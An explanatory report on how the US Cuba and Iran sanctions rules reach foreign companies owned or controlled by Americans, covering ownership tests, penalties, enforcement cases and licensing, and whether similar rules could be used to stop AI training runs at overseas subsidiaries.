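# US sanctions rules that bind foreign companies owned or controlled by Americans, and whether they could stop AI training abroad

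## Why do most US sanctions stop at the foreign subsidiary?

Economic sanctions are legal restrictions that a state imposes on dealings with a foreign country, government, company or person for reasons of foreign policy or national security. In the United States, they are mainly the job of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which writes and enforces the rules of several dozen sanctions programs. Most of these programs bind Americans and American companies wherever they operate, but not the separate companies that Americans own in other countries. The main exceptions are the programs on Cuba and Iran, whose rules also apply to a company organized under, for example, French or Canadian law if Americans own or control it. Those rules are a possible model for an order to stop the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models at the overseas subsidiaries of American firms.

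OFAC dates from December 1950, when President Truman froze Chinese and North Korean assets after China entered the Korean War. Freezing, or "blocking", is still its best-known tool. The owner keeps title to the property, but nobody under US jurisdiction may move, sell or otherwise deal in it. Other programs ban trade with a whole country, or only certain activities in one sector of its economy, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). In nearly all programs, the target is foreign but the people who must obey are American. Washington orders American companies to stop selling machine parts to a foreign ministry because it cannot order the ministry to stop buying them.

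### From emergency to regulation

Most sanctions programs rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets the president restrict transactions with a foreign element after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president must immediately send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president must also report to Congress on the threat, the planned response and the countries the measures concern, and must report again at least every six months.

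An executive order then sets out the prohibitions, usually in a few pages, and authorizes the Treasury to carry them out. OFAC turns the order into regulations, with a separate part of the Code of Federal Regulations for each program. Company lawyers work mainly from these regulations, which contain the definitions, detailed bans and exceptions.

Congress meant emergencies to be rare and short, but presidents have declared many and kept them going for years. In *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service study, Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) counted 69 emergencies that presidents had declared under the act by January 2024. Of these, 39 were still running, and the average emergency had lasted nearly nine years. Each one lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal has become routine. Congress can end an emergency only by a joint resolution,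 which a president can veto, and at the time of the count it had never ended one against a president's wishes. A president who wanted to use IEEPA against some kind of AI work would therefore find the procedure easy. The harder questions are what the act allows an order to cover and whom it can bind.

Once the regulations are in force, OFAC can make exceptions through licenses. A general license permits a type of transaction for everyone who meets its terms, with no need to apply. A specific license permits a particular transaction for a named applicant. OFAC can therefore allow some banned transactions and keep the ban on others without a new order from the president.

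OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, which means that a company may have to pay even if it neither knew nor had reason to know that it was breaking the rules. The civil maximum for each violation of an IEEPA program is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an unlawful contract worth $10 million carries a possible penalty of $20 million. The $377,700 figure dates from January 2025 and did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the inflation data needed for the yearly adjustment (Baker McKenzie, *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*). Criminal penalties can reach a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. OFAC has ten years to bring a civil case. It weighs the circumstances, and may halve the starting point for the penalty if a company comes forward on its own.

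### The parent, the branch and the subsidiary

Most US sanctions programs apply to "US persons". The term usually covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone inside the United States, and companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches. Each program's regulations contain their own definition, according to *OFAC FAQ 11*, the agency's public answer on who must comply.

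Suppose a software company organized under Delaware law runs a Dublin office as a branch and also owns every share of an Irish company nearby. A new IEEPA program then forbids US persons to sell services to a certain country, and a customer there asks the Delaware company, its branch and the Irish company for quotes.

The Delaware parent has to refuse the sale, and so does its Dublin branch, even if everyone who works there is Irish and Irish law allows the sale. A foreign branch is an overseas office that is legally part of the US company. The contracts its managers sign and the debts it takes on are the parent's, so a ban on the parent could hardly exclude the branch.

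The Irish company may make the sale. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, organized under another country's law, that a US company owns or controls. This one was organized under Irish law, owns its own assets, signs contracts in its own name and is liable for its own debts. The parent owns shares in the company, not the business itself. The usual definition of a US person depends on the law under which a company was organized, so it does not cover the subsidiary, even if the parent appoints every director and collects all the profit.

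Under most US sanctions, the same corporate group can lawfully make a sale through a Dublin subsidiary but not through a Dublin branch, so the outcome depends heavily on legal form. The distinction exists because Ireland regards the subsidiary as an Irish company, subject to Irish law and courts, and an American order to it can conflict with what the Irish authorities want. With a branch, the US government can at least argue that it is regulating an American company's own conduct.

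US sanctions still limit what the subsidiary can do. An American citizen on its staff remains a US person and may not work on the sale. Some programs restrict the re-export of certain American goods, technology or services, whoever re-exports them. A foreign company also breaks US law if it causes a US person to commit a violation, and this rule covers many ordinary payments because dollar transfers usually pass through an American bank. Commentary attached to a published copy of *OFAC FAQ 11* cites a 2016 penalty against the British bank Barclays over dollar payments for one of its non-American customers. The commentator thinks enforcement has become so aggressive that it makes little sense to say foreign companies need not comply.

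OFAC can also use secondary sanctions, which freeze a foreign company's property or cut it off from American banks if it deals with a target. The threat is serious, but it has little to do with ownership, because OFAC can make it against any foreign company, including one with no American shareholders.

An ordinary sanctions program does not cover a US company's Irish subsidiary that uses its own non-American staff, takes payment in euros and supplies nothing of American origin, although secondary sanctions may still deter it. Brookings' *IEEPA and Its Limits* summarizes a December 2024 session in which Brad Brooks-Rubin, a former State Department sanctions adviser, told congressional staff that sanctions are not directly enforceable against the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. That is true of most programs, but the Cuba and Iran rules bind foreign companies that Americans own or control,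 and the North Korea program has a narrower provision aimed at the foreign subsidiaries of US financial institutions. Under the Cuba or Iran rules, the Irish subsidiary would have to turn the customer down, as its parent would.

Formally, the usual limit comes from drafting, because some programs use the term "US person" where others use wider words. It is less clear how free a president is to choose the wider words. IEEPA refers to persons and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and much depends on whether that phrase can cover a company organized in Dublin because Americans own its shares.

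### Why Cuba has a different statute

The two main exceptions have different legal bases, for reasons that go back to the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA), which Congress passed in 1917 to control commerce with Germany and its allies. In 1933 Congress extended the act's economic powers to any national emergency a president declared, even in peacetime. Later presidents relied on the emergency Truman declared over Korea in 1950 to impose sanctions on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia. The Treasury issued the Cuban Assets Control Regulations under TWEA on July 8, 1963 (OFAC 2016).

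Presidents used the act for some purposes that had little to do with enemies. In 1968 President Johnson relied on the same Korean emergency, by then 17 years old, to limit how much American companies could invest abroad, because he wanted to protect the dollar. In 1971 President Nixon declared a new emergency and put a 10 percent surcharge on dutiable imports. Casey and colleagues show that congressional committees cited Johnson's investment controls among their examples of presidents abusing the act. The controls are an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes to use emergency powers over American business overseas, because Congress pointed to them as a reason to cut those powers back.

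Congress cut the president's emergency powers in two steps. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 set rules for declaring, renewing and ending emergencies. Then, in December 1977, Congress confined TWEA to wartime and passed IEEPA for peacetime emergencies, with narrower powers and more reporting requirements. For instance, IEEPA gave presidents no authority over purely domestic transactions and originally didn't let them take permanent ownership of foreign property.

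But Congress did not want to upset existing embargoes, so it let presidents keep using the old TWEA powers against any country that was subject to them on July 1, 1977, provided that they kept renewing them. Cuba was one of those countries, and the Cuba program still runs under TWEA. Iran was not, because the first Iran emergency came in 1979, after the seizure of the US embassy staff in Tehran. TWEA is closed to new programs except in war, so anyone who wants to copy the Cuba rule for a new purpose has to use IEEPA or get a new law from Congress.

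### Training runs and the threat of November 2026

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It often takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its output. The company that designs the model may rent the computers from a cloud provider, which may in turn rent the building from a property company.

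The developer, the cloud provider and the landlord involved in a training run can each be a corporate group with members in several countries. An American developer might sign for computing time through its Irish subsidiary, the machines might belong to the Finnish subsidiary of an American cloud provider, and the landlord might be a Finnish company with no American owners. If engineers in California start and monitor the run, an ordinary ban that applies to US persons already covers them. If the Irish subsidiary's staff do the work from Dublin and none of them is American, the ban covers the two American parents but not the Irish and Finnish subsidiaries carrying out the run.

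On November 20, 2026, President Trump told a White House news conference that US companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centers in other countries, and said that China would otherwise "take all of them". He said companies could still build abroad if they paid, but singled out a planned data center in Finland as one the administration would not allow (Mollman, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, 2026). Trump added that he had not yet mentioned the idea to his officials. He gave no details of how he would enforce it (Associated Press, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, 2026).

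He named no legal authority either, according to *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Only Congress can impose federal taxes, and *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) says the president left open whether he would go to Congress or try to use existing powers. The article adds that American companies often need data centers abroad for reliability and speed, and because some countries require companies to process data locally.

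The threat was meant to bring construction back to the United States. A halt to AI training abroad raises a problem that a tax mostly avoids. A tax can fall on the American parent, which is well within reach of US law. A ban on training has to stop the people who run the computers, and abroad they may work for a company that belongs to the legal system of the host country, meaning the country where the subsidiary is incorporated or operates. Washington could order the parent to make its subsidiary stop, which is a separate technique with its own history, or it could address the subsidiary directly, as the Cuba and Iran rules do. Could a president use IEEPA to order the foreign-incorporated company itself to halt training?

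## How does the Cuba embargo bind foreign subsidiaries?

The Cuba embargo reaches foreign-incorporated companies because the Cuban Assets Control Regulations apply to any "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", rather than to "US persons". The definition in section 515.329 covers the Irish software company because its owner is American.

### Who is subject to US jurisdiction?

The definition has four paragraphs, published under *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* in the eCFR, the government's online Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph (a) covers US citizens and residents, wherever they are. Paragraph (b) covers anyone within the United States, including visitors. Paragraph (c) covers any organization formed under federal or state law, which includes both the Delaware parent and its Dublin branch. These first three paragraphs are much like the usual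 definition of a US person.

Paragraph (d) adds any corporation, partnership, association or other organization, "wherever organized or doing business", that the individuals in paragraph (a) or the organizations in paragraph (c) own or control. A US company's Dublin subsidiary is therefore covered, even if the goods are not American, the payment does not pass through New York and no American worked on the deal. Businesses owned by individual Americans are covered too, so a Texan's bar in Mexico City may not stock Cuban rum.

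Paragraph (d) refers back to paragraphs (a) and (c) but not to (b), so it does not cover a company merely because the company's owner is within the United States. The New York branch of a Japanese bank is within the United States and must obey the embargo there, but that does not make the bank's Singapore subsidiary subject to the embargo.

The neighboring definition supports the opposite conclusion. Section 515.330, which dates from July 1963, defines a person "within the United States". According to the text on TURBOFAC, a commentary service on OFAC's rules, the term also includes organizations that US residents or companies own or control, wherever they do business, so a Toronto company with an American owner is legally within the United States for some purposes.

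### The prohibition behind the definition

The main ban is in section 515.201 of the eCFR's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations*, as section 515.329 forbids nothing by itself. Section 515.201 forbids a person subject to US jurisdiction to deal in any property in which Cuba or a Cuban national has had a direct or indirect interest at any time since July 8, 1963. It also forbids such a person to make payments or transfers of credit on Cuba's behalf, and it forbids transactions meant to evade either ban. The regulations define "property" very broadly, including contracts and services.

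Suppose a Cuban hotel group asks the Irish subsidiary for booking software. The hotel group is a Cuban national, and the contract would be property in which it has an interest. Signing would be a dealing in that property, and the subsidiary is subject to US jurisdiction under paragraph (d). The subsidiary must therefore refuse unless OFAC has issued a license. An Irish competitor with Irish shareholders could sign the same contract without breaking this ban.

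A separate rule on goods, section 515.204, forbids anyone subject to US jurisdiction to buy, transport or otherwise deal in merchandise outside the United States if it comes from Cuba, has passed through Cuba or contains anything grown or made there. An American-owned confectioner in Germany therefore may not buy Cuban sugar from a Dutch dealer, even if the American parent plays no part in the purchase and the confectioner sells all its sweets in Germany.

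The embargo still allows American-owned foreign firms a few kinds of transactions. They may refuel Cuban ships and aircraft under a general license that dates from 1977. The regulations also exempt exports of books, films and other existing informational materials to Cuba, and donations of food to private recipients there. Another general license lets these firms serve individual Cubans in third countries, as long as the transaction does not involve commercial exports to or from Cuba.

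### What do "owned" and "controlled" mean?

The regulations do not define "owned" or "controlled" and give no percentage for either. In practice OFAC treats majority American ownership as enough, as several of its penalty cases show. "Controlled" presumably adds companies in which Americans hold a smaller stake but choose most of the directors or run the business. The regulations do not settle whether an equal joint venture between an American and a French company is covered, so a careful company would ask OFAC before signing a Cuban contract.

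A small American shareholding does not bring a foreign company under the embargo, so a Spanish hotel chain operating in Cuba would not be in breach just because an American pension fund owned a few of its shares. Guidance reproduced by the U.S.-Cuba Trade and Economic Council, a private business group, allows Americans to buy shares in a business with Cuban dealings on the secondary market, as long as they do not acquire a controlling interest.

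OFAC does not accept that an American group can escape the embargo by placing a foreign holding company between itself and a subsidiary. A literal reading of paragraph (d) might allow this, because the paragraph covers companies that belong to US citizens, residents or companies but does not expressly cover a company that belongs to another foreign subsidiary. TURBOFAC describes a case in which OFAC treated a Chinese company as subject to US jurisdiction although its American owner held it through a company in the British Virgin Islands. OFAC's reading seems right, since few multinationals hold their operating companies directly and the rule would otherwise catch very little.

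### From loose control to licensing, 1963 to 1975

President Kennedy imposed the trade embargo in 1962, and the Treasury issued the regulations the following year (Congressional Research Service, *Cuba Sanctions*, 2018). The regulations covered foreign subsidiaries from the start, but a general license, section 515.541, initially allowed subsidiaries other than banks to do business with Cuba on their own account, subject to limits on strategic goods and American components.

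The rules instead bound individual Americans. A US citizen who sat on a subsidiary's board or worked as one of its managers could break US law by approving a Cuban sale. Officials also informally pressed American parent companies to keep their subsidiaries out of Cuba, and called this "moral suasion". Neither method was hard to get around. State Department officials noted in a paper on options for changing the policy that companies had avoided the licensing restrictions by changing a subsidiary's directors. They considered holding the parent responsible, which they thought would tighten the restrictions.

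Host countries still objected. In 1974 Argentina insisted that the local subsidiaries of Ford, General Motors and Chrysler fill Cuban orders for vehicles, and the US government gave way and licensed the sales. A dispute with Canada over locomotives followed that year. According to the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, several Latin American countries by then regarded the controls on subsidiaries as "a direct challenge to national sovereignty".

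The policy changed in 1975. At a meeting in San José in late July, the Organization of American States ended its mandatory sanctions on Cuba. On August 21 the State Department announced that it would license subsidiaries' trade with Cuba in foreign-made goods where local law or policy favored such trade. An editorial note to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* quotes the announcement. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 305* records President Ford's decision that the United States should end its restrictions on third countries that traded with Cuba, in part by granting licenses to subsidiaries.

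The Treasury added the policy to the regulations as section 515.559 on October 8, 1975, and repealed the old general license. According to a timeline from the A-Mark Foundation, the change moved responsibility from officers and directors to the overseas businesses. The company itself now needed a license, so replacing an American director with a Canadian no longer helped, but a subsidiary whose host government favored the trade could expect to get one.

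The licenses came with conditions meant to limit American involvement in the trade. The goods had to be non-strategic, and the subsidiary could not transfer American technical data beyond what customers needed for maintenance, repair and operation. Any American parts needed separate approval from the Commerce Department. The subsidiary could not use dollar accounts, and it could offer only normal short-term credit.

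The Treasury enforced the distinction between a subsidiary's own business and its parent's. In a letter to Senator Lloyd Bentsen, held by the Ford Library, it reported on license applications since August 1975 involving 23 third countries. It had refused some because US citizens were going to travel to Cuba, some because the subsidiary wanted to bring Cuban goods into a country other than its own, and some because the American parent had arranged the deal.

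### How much trade did the licenses allow?

Figures for the licensed trade differ by a factor of about eleven. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reported in 1994 that the Treasury issued 2,938 licenses to foreign subsidiaries between 1980 and 1992 and authorized $407 million in exports to Cuba. The U.S.-Cuba Trade and Economic Council puts licensed subsidiary trade over the same years at $4.563 billion.

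The figures differ partly because GAO's covers only exports to Cuba, while the council's covers trade with Cuban enterprises, including what the subsidiaries bought. But for both totals to be right, purchases from Cuba would have to make up about nine-tenths of the trade, which seems too high.

Writers most often quote $718 million for 1991 alone, a figure from a Treasury analysis that counts trade in both directions. It fits the council's total much better than GAO's. The council's total works out at about $350 million a year, and in 1991 Cuba was losing its Soviet suppliers and looking for others. The $718 million is probably a fair indication of scale, but it measures the subsidiaries' trade, and their profits would have been far smaller.

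### The 1992 bar on licenses

Congress ended most of this trade with the Cuban Democracy Act, which became law on October 23, 1992. Treasury regulations already forbade subsidiaries to trade with Cuba (sections 515.201 and 515.329), but OFAC could license exceptions under section 515.559. Section 1706 of the act bars OFAC from issuing those licenses.

OFAC may still license transactions under three narrow exceptions. The first covers contracts that predate the act. The second covers exports of medicine and medical supplies, unless, for instance, officials think the buyer is likely to re-export them or officials cannot verify how they will be used. The third covers telecommunications equipment necessary for service between the United States and Cuba. In each case the applicant must also meet the 1975 conditions.

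TURBOFAC's *Transactions by American owned or controlled foreign firms with Cuba* remarks on the "odd history" of section 515.559. The section still contains the licensing policy of the 1970s and 1980s, which says that licenses "will be issued in appropriate cases", but its opening paragraph rules out nearly all of those cases.

The bar has outlasted attempts to relax the embargo. In October 2016, as the Obama administration eased exports to Cuba, OFAC noted that its general license for transactions connected with approved exports still did not cover a US-owned company in a third country that wanted to sell Cuba goods made outside the United States and Cuba. An Ohio manufacturer with Commerce Department approval could therefore ship a machine from Ohio to Havana, but its Mexican subsidiary could not ship the same machine from a factory in Monterrey without a specific license, which the 1992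 act would usually forbid OFAC to issue. A president cannot change this alone. In 1996 Congress went further than the 1992 act and wrote the whole embargo into statute.

### Penalties without proof of knowledge

The Cuban Democracy Act also let the Treasury impose civil penalties under TWEA, at first up to $50,000 per violation. Before 1992, the government could fine someone for breaching the Cuba regulations only by bringing a criminal case. Inflation adjustments raised the maximum civil penalty to $111,308 in January 2025. Like the IEEPA maximum, it did not rise in 2026.

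Civil liability is strict, as it is under IEEPA. OFAC must show that the company fell within section 515.329, that it dealt in something in which Cuba or a Cuban national had an interest, and that no license or exemption applied. It doesn't have to show that the company's managers knew any of this, though the penalty is higher for reckless or deliberate conduct.

IEEPA allows a penalty of up to twice the transaction's value, but TWEA does not, so a single unlawful contract worth $10 million would expose a company to a penalty of at most $111,308. Most companies that break the embargo do so more than once, however. Each booking, shipment or payment can count as a separate violation, so a subsidiary with thousands of small Cuban sales may face a larger maximum penalty than one with a single huge sale.

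Criminal liability, by contrast, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant acted willfully. A convicted company faces a fine of up to $1 million, and a convicted individual faces up to ten years in prison.

### Who has paid?

The largest of the cases here involved CWT, a business travel company also known as Carlson Wagonlit Travel and headquartered in the Netherlands. It became subject to the Cuba rule in 2006, when American investors became its majority owners, but took more than four years to recognize that the embargo applied to it. Its offices, mostly outside the United States, continued arranging travel to and from Cuba until 2012, for 44,430 people.

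In April 2014 CWT, a Dutch company, agreed to pay OFAC $5,990,490, or about $135 a traveler, over services that European law allowed it to sell. The theoretical maximum was about $2.9 billion, at the ceiling then in force of $65,000 per violation. OFAC settled for far less because CWT had reported itself and the agency did not consider the case egregious.

In a much smaller case, the ownership test reached a Canadian company whose ultimate parent was Japanese. Honda Canada Finance financed 13 car leases for the Cuban embassy in Ottawa between 2011 and 2014. The cars never went to Cuba. Honda Canada Finance's majority owner was American Honda Finance, a California company within the Japanese Honda group, which paid $87,255 over the leases in June 2017. Paragraph (d) requires only that an American company somewhere above the subsidiary own or control it.

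AppliChem's conduct was much worse. The American manufacturer Illinois Tool Works bought AppliChem, a German maker of laboratory chemicals, at the start of 2012 and told its managers to stop selling to Cuba. They continued until 2016, and hid the sales by routing the paperwork through outside firms and referring to Cuba as the "Caribbean" in their procedures. OFAC found 304 violations and in February 2019 imposed a penalty of $5,512,564 on AppliChem itself. That is only slightly less than CWT paid for nearly 150 times as many violations, which suggests how much concealment can raise a penalty. The case also suggests a weakness in relying on American parents to control their foreign subsidiaries, since AppliChem's managers ignored the order for four years.

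In the most recent of these settlements, from July 2025, Key Holding, a logistics company based in Delaware, paid $608,825 because its Colombian subsidiary had handled 36 freight shipments to Cuba in 2022 and 2023. The maximum penalty could have been about $4 million. As in the Honda case, the parent paid for what its subsidiary did. OFAC can also pursue the foreign company, as it did with CWT and AppliChem, but an American parent is often easier to settle with.

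Criminal prosecutions over subsidiary trade are rare. The best-known is *United States v. Brodie*, which concerned Bro-Tech, a Pennsylvania company trading as Purolite that sold its water-purification resins to Cuba through subsidiaries in Canada and Britain. In April 2002 a Philadelphia jury convicted the company, senior executives Stefan Brodie and his brother Donald, and James Sabzali, a Canadian sales manager. Some of the counts against Sabzali concerned sales he made while living in Canada. The court had already rejected Canadian and British countermeasures against the embargo as a defense.

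In 2003 the trial judge set aside the convictions, ordering a new trial for the company, Stefan Brodie and Sabzali because of the prosecution's conduct, and acquitting Donald Brodie. Sabzali then made a plea deal and received a $10,000 fine and a year's probation. In 2005 a federal appeals court reinstated the verdict against Donald Brodie, holding that the jury could reasonably find that he had knowingly joined the effort to get around the embargo. The government had shown that it could prosecute sales by foreign subsidiaries, but the litigation took five years and the one Canadian involved received a fairly light punishment.

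### A second Cuba program in 2026

Since May 2026 the United States has run two Cuba sanctions programs. On May 1 President Trump signed Executive Order 14404, which uses IEEPA to let the government freeze the property of foreign persons who, for instance, operate in Cuba's energy, mining or financial sectors. The older regulations remain in force under TWEA, and OFAC (2026) described the two authorities as working in parallel. On August 20 the president extended the TWEA powers over Cuba until September 14, 2027 (*Continuation of the Exercise of Certain Authorities*, Federal Register, 2026).

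The two programs treat foreign companies differently depending on who owns them. After the government sanctioned GAESA, a conglomerate controlled by the Cuban military, OFAC said it did not intend to target foreign companies that wound down their dealings with the group by June 5. American-owned foreign companies got no such grace period, because the older rules had long forbidden them to deal with GAESA. When the government sanctioned two more Cuban entities, GECOMEX and GEMAR, OFAC set an August 12 deadline for other foreign companies and again reminded persons subject to US jurisdiction that the ban still applied to them.

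OFAC tightened the older regulations on September 30 and put separate regulations for the new order into effect the same day, according to the agency's notice, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' blog post *September 29, 2026* (2026). One amendment ended the "U-turn" license, which had let American banks process Cuba-related dollar payments that began and ended abroad. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explain that banks may now reject such payments but not process them. American-owned foreign companies had never been able to use the license, because it required that neither the sender nor the recipient be subject to US jurisdiction. The change mostly hurts their competitors, which could previously take dollars for a Cuban sale.

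The September amendments that OFAC explained in its new answers dealt with travel, banking and the list of restricted Cuban entities, and did not change the ownership test. The new regulations do not appear to copy that test. In a November answer about payments at Cuban ports, OFAC referred to "U.S. persons" under the new program and to "persons subject to U.S. jurisdiction" under the old one. An American-owned company in Dublin considering a Cuban contract still has to check the 1963 regulations first.

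## How does the Iran rule bind foreign subsidiaries?

Section 560.215 of the Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations, the Iran rule, binds American-owned foreign companies under IEEPA, the act a president would have to use for any new program. It is much newer than the Cuba rule. For most of the history of the Iran sanctions, a US company's foreign subsidiary could sell to Iran as long as no American took part, until Congress ended that in 2012.

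### From statute to regulation

The present trade ban on Iran rests on an emergency that President Clinton declared in March 1995. The rules that followed bound US persons and also barred them from approving, financing, facilitating or guaranteeing a foreign company's dealings with Iran, so an American parent could not approve its subsidiary's sales to Iran. A subsidiary could still trade with Iran if its own foreign managers made those decisions.

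Section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, which President Obama signed on August 10, 2012, removed that freedom. It directed him to bar foreign companies owned or controlled by US persons from knowingly dealing with Iran in any way that IEEPA orders or regulations prohibited for US persons, according to OFAC's notice in the Federal Register (2012). It also made the American owner liable for civil penalties if the foreign company broke the ban.

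Obama imposed the ban 60 days later, on October 9, through section 4 of Executive Order 13628. The order cited both IEEPA and the new act, so it does not settle whether a president could have imposed it under IEEPA alone. OFAC added section 560.215 to its regulations on December 26 without publishing a draft for comment or delaying the effective date, because the law exempts rules involving foreign affairs from both requirements.

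Companies had two ways out of their existing Iranian business. One was a general license, section 560.555, which let subsidiaries wind down their dealings from October 9, 2012, to March 8, 2013, as long as no US person took part and none of the winding down took place in the United States. OFAC issued the license in late December, and it applied retroactively to the eleven weeks since October 9.

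An American parent could also avoid penalties for its subsidiary's violations by selling the subsidiary, or ending its business with it, by February 6, 2013. It had to give up both ownership and control, so selling a few shares was not enough. That deadline has passed, so a parent that discovers Iranian sales at its subsidiary today cannot avoid a penalty by selling the subsidiary.

The ban is now in section 8 of Executive Order 13846, which President Trump issued in 2018 after withdrawing the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. That order replaced Executive Order 13628 as the basis of the rule. OFAC's *What is the prohibition on U.S.-owned or -controlled foreign entities* (2018) explains that a savings clause kept section 560.215 and existing licenses in force.

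### Which dealings does the rule forbid?

The rule applies to any entity that a US person owns or controls and that is "established or maintained outside the United States". The eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) define "entity" to include partnerships, trusts and joint ventures as well as corporations.

The Iran regulations use a separate ban to bind foreign companies that US persons own or control, rather than widening the definition of "US person". The Cuba embargo instead counts such companies among the persons subject to US jurisdiction. TURBOFAC describes the Iran program as the only one under IEEPA that extends most of the prohibitions on US persons to all such companies.

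The rule's definition of "US person" includes anyone who is in the United States, which has an odd result. If a French consultant who owns a small firm in Lyon spends a month working in New York, the rule, read literally, covers the Lyon firm for that month. The Cuba definition avoids this by leaving visitors out of its ownership paragraph. OFAC is unlikely to pursue the Lyon firm, but a new order that copied the Iran wording would have the same problem.

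The foreign company must also act "knowingly", meaning with actual knowledge or reason to know. If an Irish subsidiary sells software to a Dubai trading firm that secretly belongs to an Iranian ministry, and nothing about the deal suggests this, the subsidiary has not broken the rule. Its Delaware parent could be liable for making the same sale, because US persons can face civil liability even without knowledge or reason to know. In practice, the "reason to know" standard removes much of the subsidiary's advantage, because a company cannot ignore obvious signs that its goods are going to Iran.

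The ban covers dealings with the government of Iran, including its central bank and the companies it owns anywhere in the world. It also covers dealings with companies organized under Iranian law, people who ordinarily live in Iran, anyone who is in Iran, and businesses that any of these own or control. A foreign subsidiary therefore can't deal with a Hamburg trading company whose owners are in Tehran, but nationality alone doesn't bar it from dealing with an Iranian engineer who has settled in Milan.

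The ban also covers indirect dealings, so a subsidiary cannot avoid it by selling through a distributor in a third country. But it applies only if an Iranian party is involved in the transaction. US persons may not deal in goods of Iranian origin, whoever is selling them, and section 560.215 does not fully extend that restriction to foreign subsidiaries. A US company's British subsidiary could probably buy an old Persian carpet from a London dealer, while its parent could not. The Cuba embargo is stricter on this point, because it forbids American-owned foreign companies to buy Cuban goods from anyone.

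The rule prohibits the foreign company's dealings with Iran only if the regulations would prohibit them for a US person. If an exemption lets a New York publisher sell existing books to Iran, the publisher's London subsidiary may sell them too. Congress also exempted US intelligence activities and one gas project, which was to pipe gas to Turkey and Europe from the Shah Deniz field in Azerbaijan's part of the Caspian Sea. The gas exemption ends if the president certifies to Congress that an Iranian entity has increased its share of the project since 2002 or taken on an operating role.

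### Half the shares, or control by other means

Section 560.215 defines ownership and control, which the Cuba regulations do not. A US person owns or controls a foreign entity if that person:

- holds half or more of its equity, measured by votes or by value;
- holds a majority of the seats on its board; or
- otherwise controls its actions, policies or personnel decisions.

Any one of these is enough. Suppose that the Delaware software company has stakes in several foreign firms.

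If a US company owns 60% of an Irish company, the equity test covers the Irish company even if the other shareholders appoint every director.

The Delaware company also owns half of a joint venture in Lyon, and a French company owns the other half. A 50% stake is enough for the rule to apply, so the joint venture may not sell to Iran, though the French company still may. The stake can be measured by votes or value, so the rule would also apply if the Delaware company held only 30% of the votes but its shares were worth 55% of the equity.

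Suppose a Delaware company owns only 40% of a German company but fills three of its five board seats. The rule covers the German company because the Delaware company holds a majority of the board seats, even though its stake is too small to meet the equity test. If the Delaware company gave up one of those seats, the answer would depend on who ran the business in practice. For example, a shareholders' agreement that let the Delaware company appoint the chief executive could amount to control of personnel decisions.

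The hardest case is a chain of ownership, in which the Delaware company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a Finnish company. The Delaware company's economic interest in the Finnish company is then only 36% (60% of 60%). The Dutch company's 60% stake doesn't settle whether the rule applies either, because the Dutch company is not a US person.

Even so, the rule probably covers the Finnish company. The Delaware company can normally direct the Dutch company, which can elect the Finnish board. That looks like control of the Finnish company's actions and policies. This would be less certain if minority shareholders in either company could veto important decisions. The regulation does not mention indirect holdings in this test, so OFAC has to rely on the general words about control or read "holds" broadly.

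The test also does not specify whether the stakes of two unrelated Americans who own 30% each are added together. It refers to the stake of "the United States person", in the singular. Elsewhere in the same regulations, the test for companies owned by sanctioned persons expressly counts indirect stakes and adds several owners' stakes together. The difference suggests that the two Americans do not meet the equity test unless they act together, though a careful company would ask OFAC first.

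### Licenses that follow the parent's

OFAC has issued many general licenses that let US persons do particular kinds of business with Iran, such as selling most food and medicine. Section 560.556 lets foreign subsidiaries do whatever these licenses allow US persons to do, on the same conditions. Without this section, a French subsidiary would face tighter limits than its American parent.

However, the license does not cover a foreign company's transaction if another OFAC program would forbid a US person to make it. Suppose the French subsidiary wants to sell medicine to an Iranian hospital, and the payment comes from a bank that is also on OFAC's terrorism list. The terrorism sanctions would not ordinarily bind the subsidiary, because it is not a US person. But because they would forbid an American company to make the sale, the license does not apply, and the Iran ban forbids the subsidiary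 to make it. Other sanctions programs thus indirectly restrict American-owned foreign companies, but only in their dealings with Iran.

Since a foreign subsidiary can rely on its American parent's permissions, it loses them when the parent does. On August 24, 2026, OFAC indefinitely suspended five Iran general licenses, with a wind-down period that ended on September 8, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran*. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists the license for services connected with conferences among them. Before the suspension, an American events company or its British subsidiary could have used that license to run a public conference in London that Iranian residents attended.

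A subsidiary may also apply for a specific license, for instance to sell a medical device that no general license covers. But on September 10, 2026, OFAC announced in *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) that it would presume against granting Iran-related applications unless the law required a license or there was, for example, a risk to life or environmental safety. OFAC also called Iran enforcement a top priority.

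### General License H, 2016 to 2018

The largest change in licensing came on January 16, 2016, when the nuclear agreement took effect and OFAC issued General License H, which let American-owned foreign companies do most kinds of business with Iran. The ban on US persons stayed in place, so for the next two years an Irish subsidiary could sell to Iran while its Delaware parent could not, much as before 2012.

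General License H also let US persons change a parent company's policy to allow Iranian sales, which the old ban on facilitation might otherwise have prohibited. Subsidiaries could keep using the group's ordinary computer, accounting and email systems, but Americans could not approve or arrange the sales themselves. Goods that had come from the United States stayed under separate controls, and dealings with Iran's military and police remained illegal.

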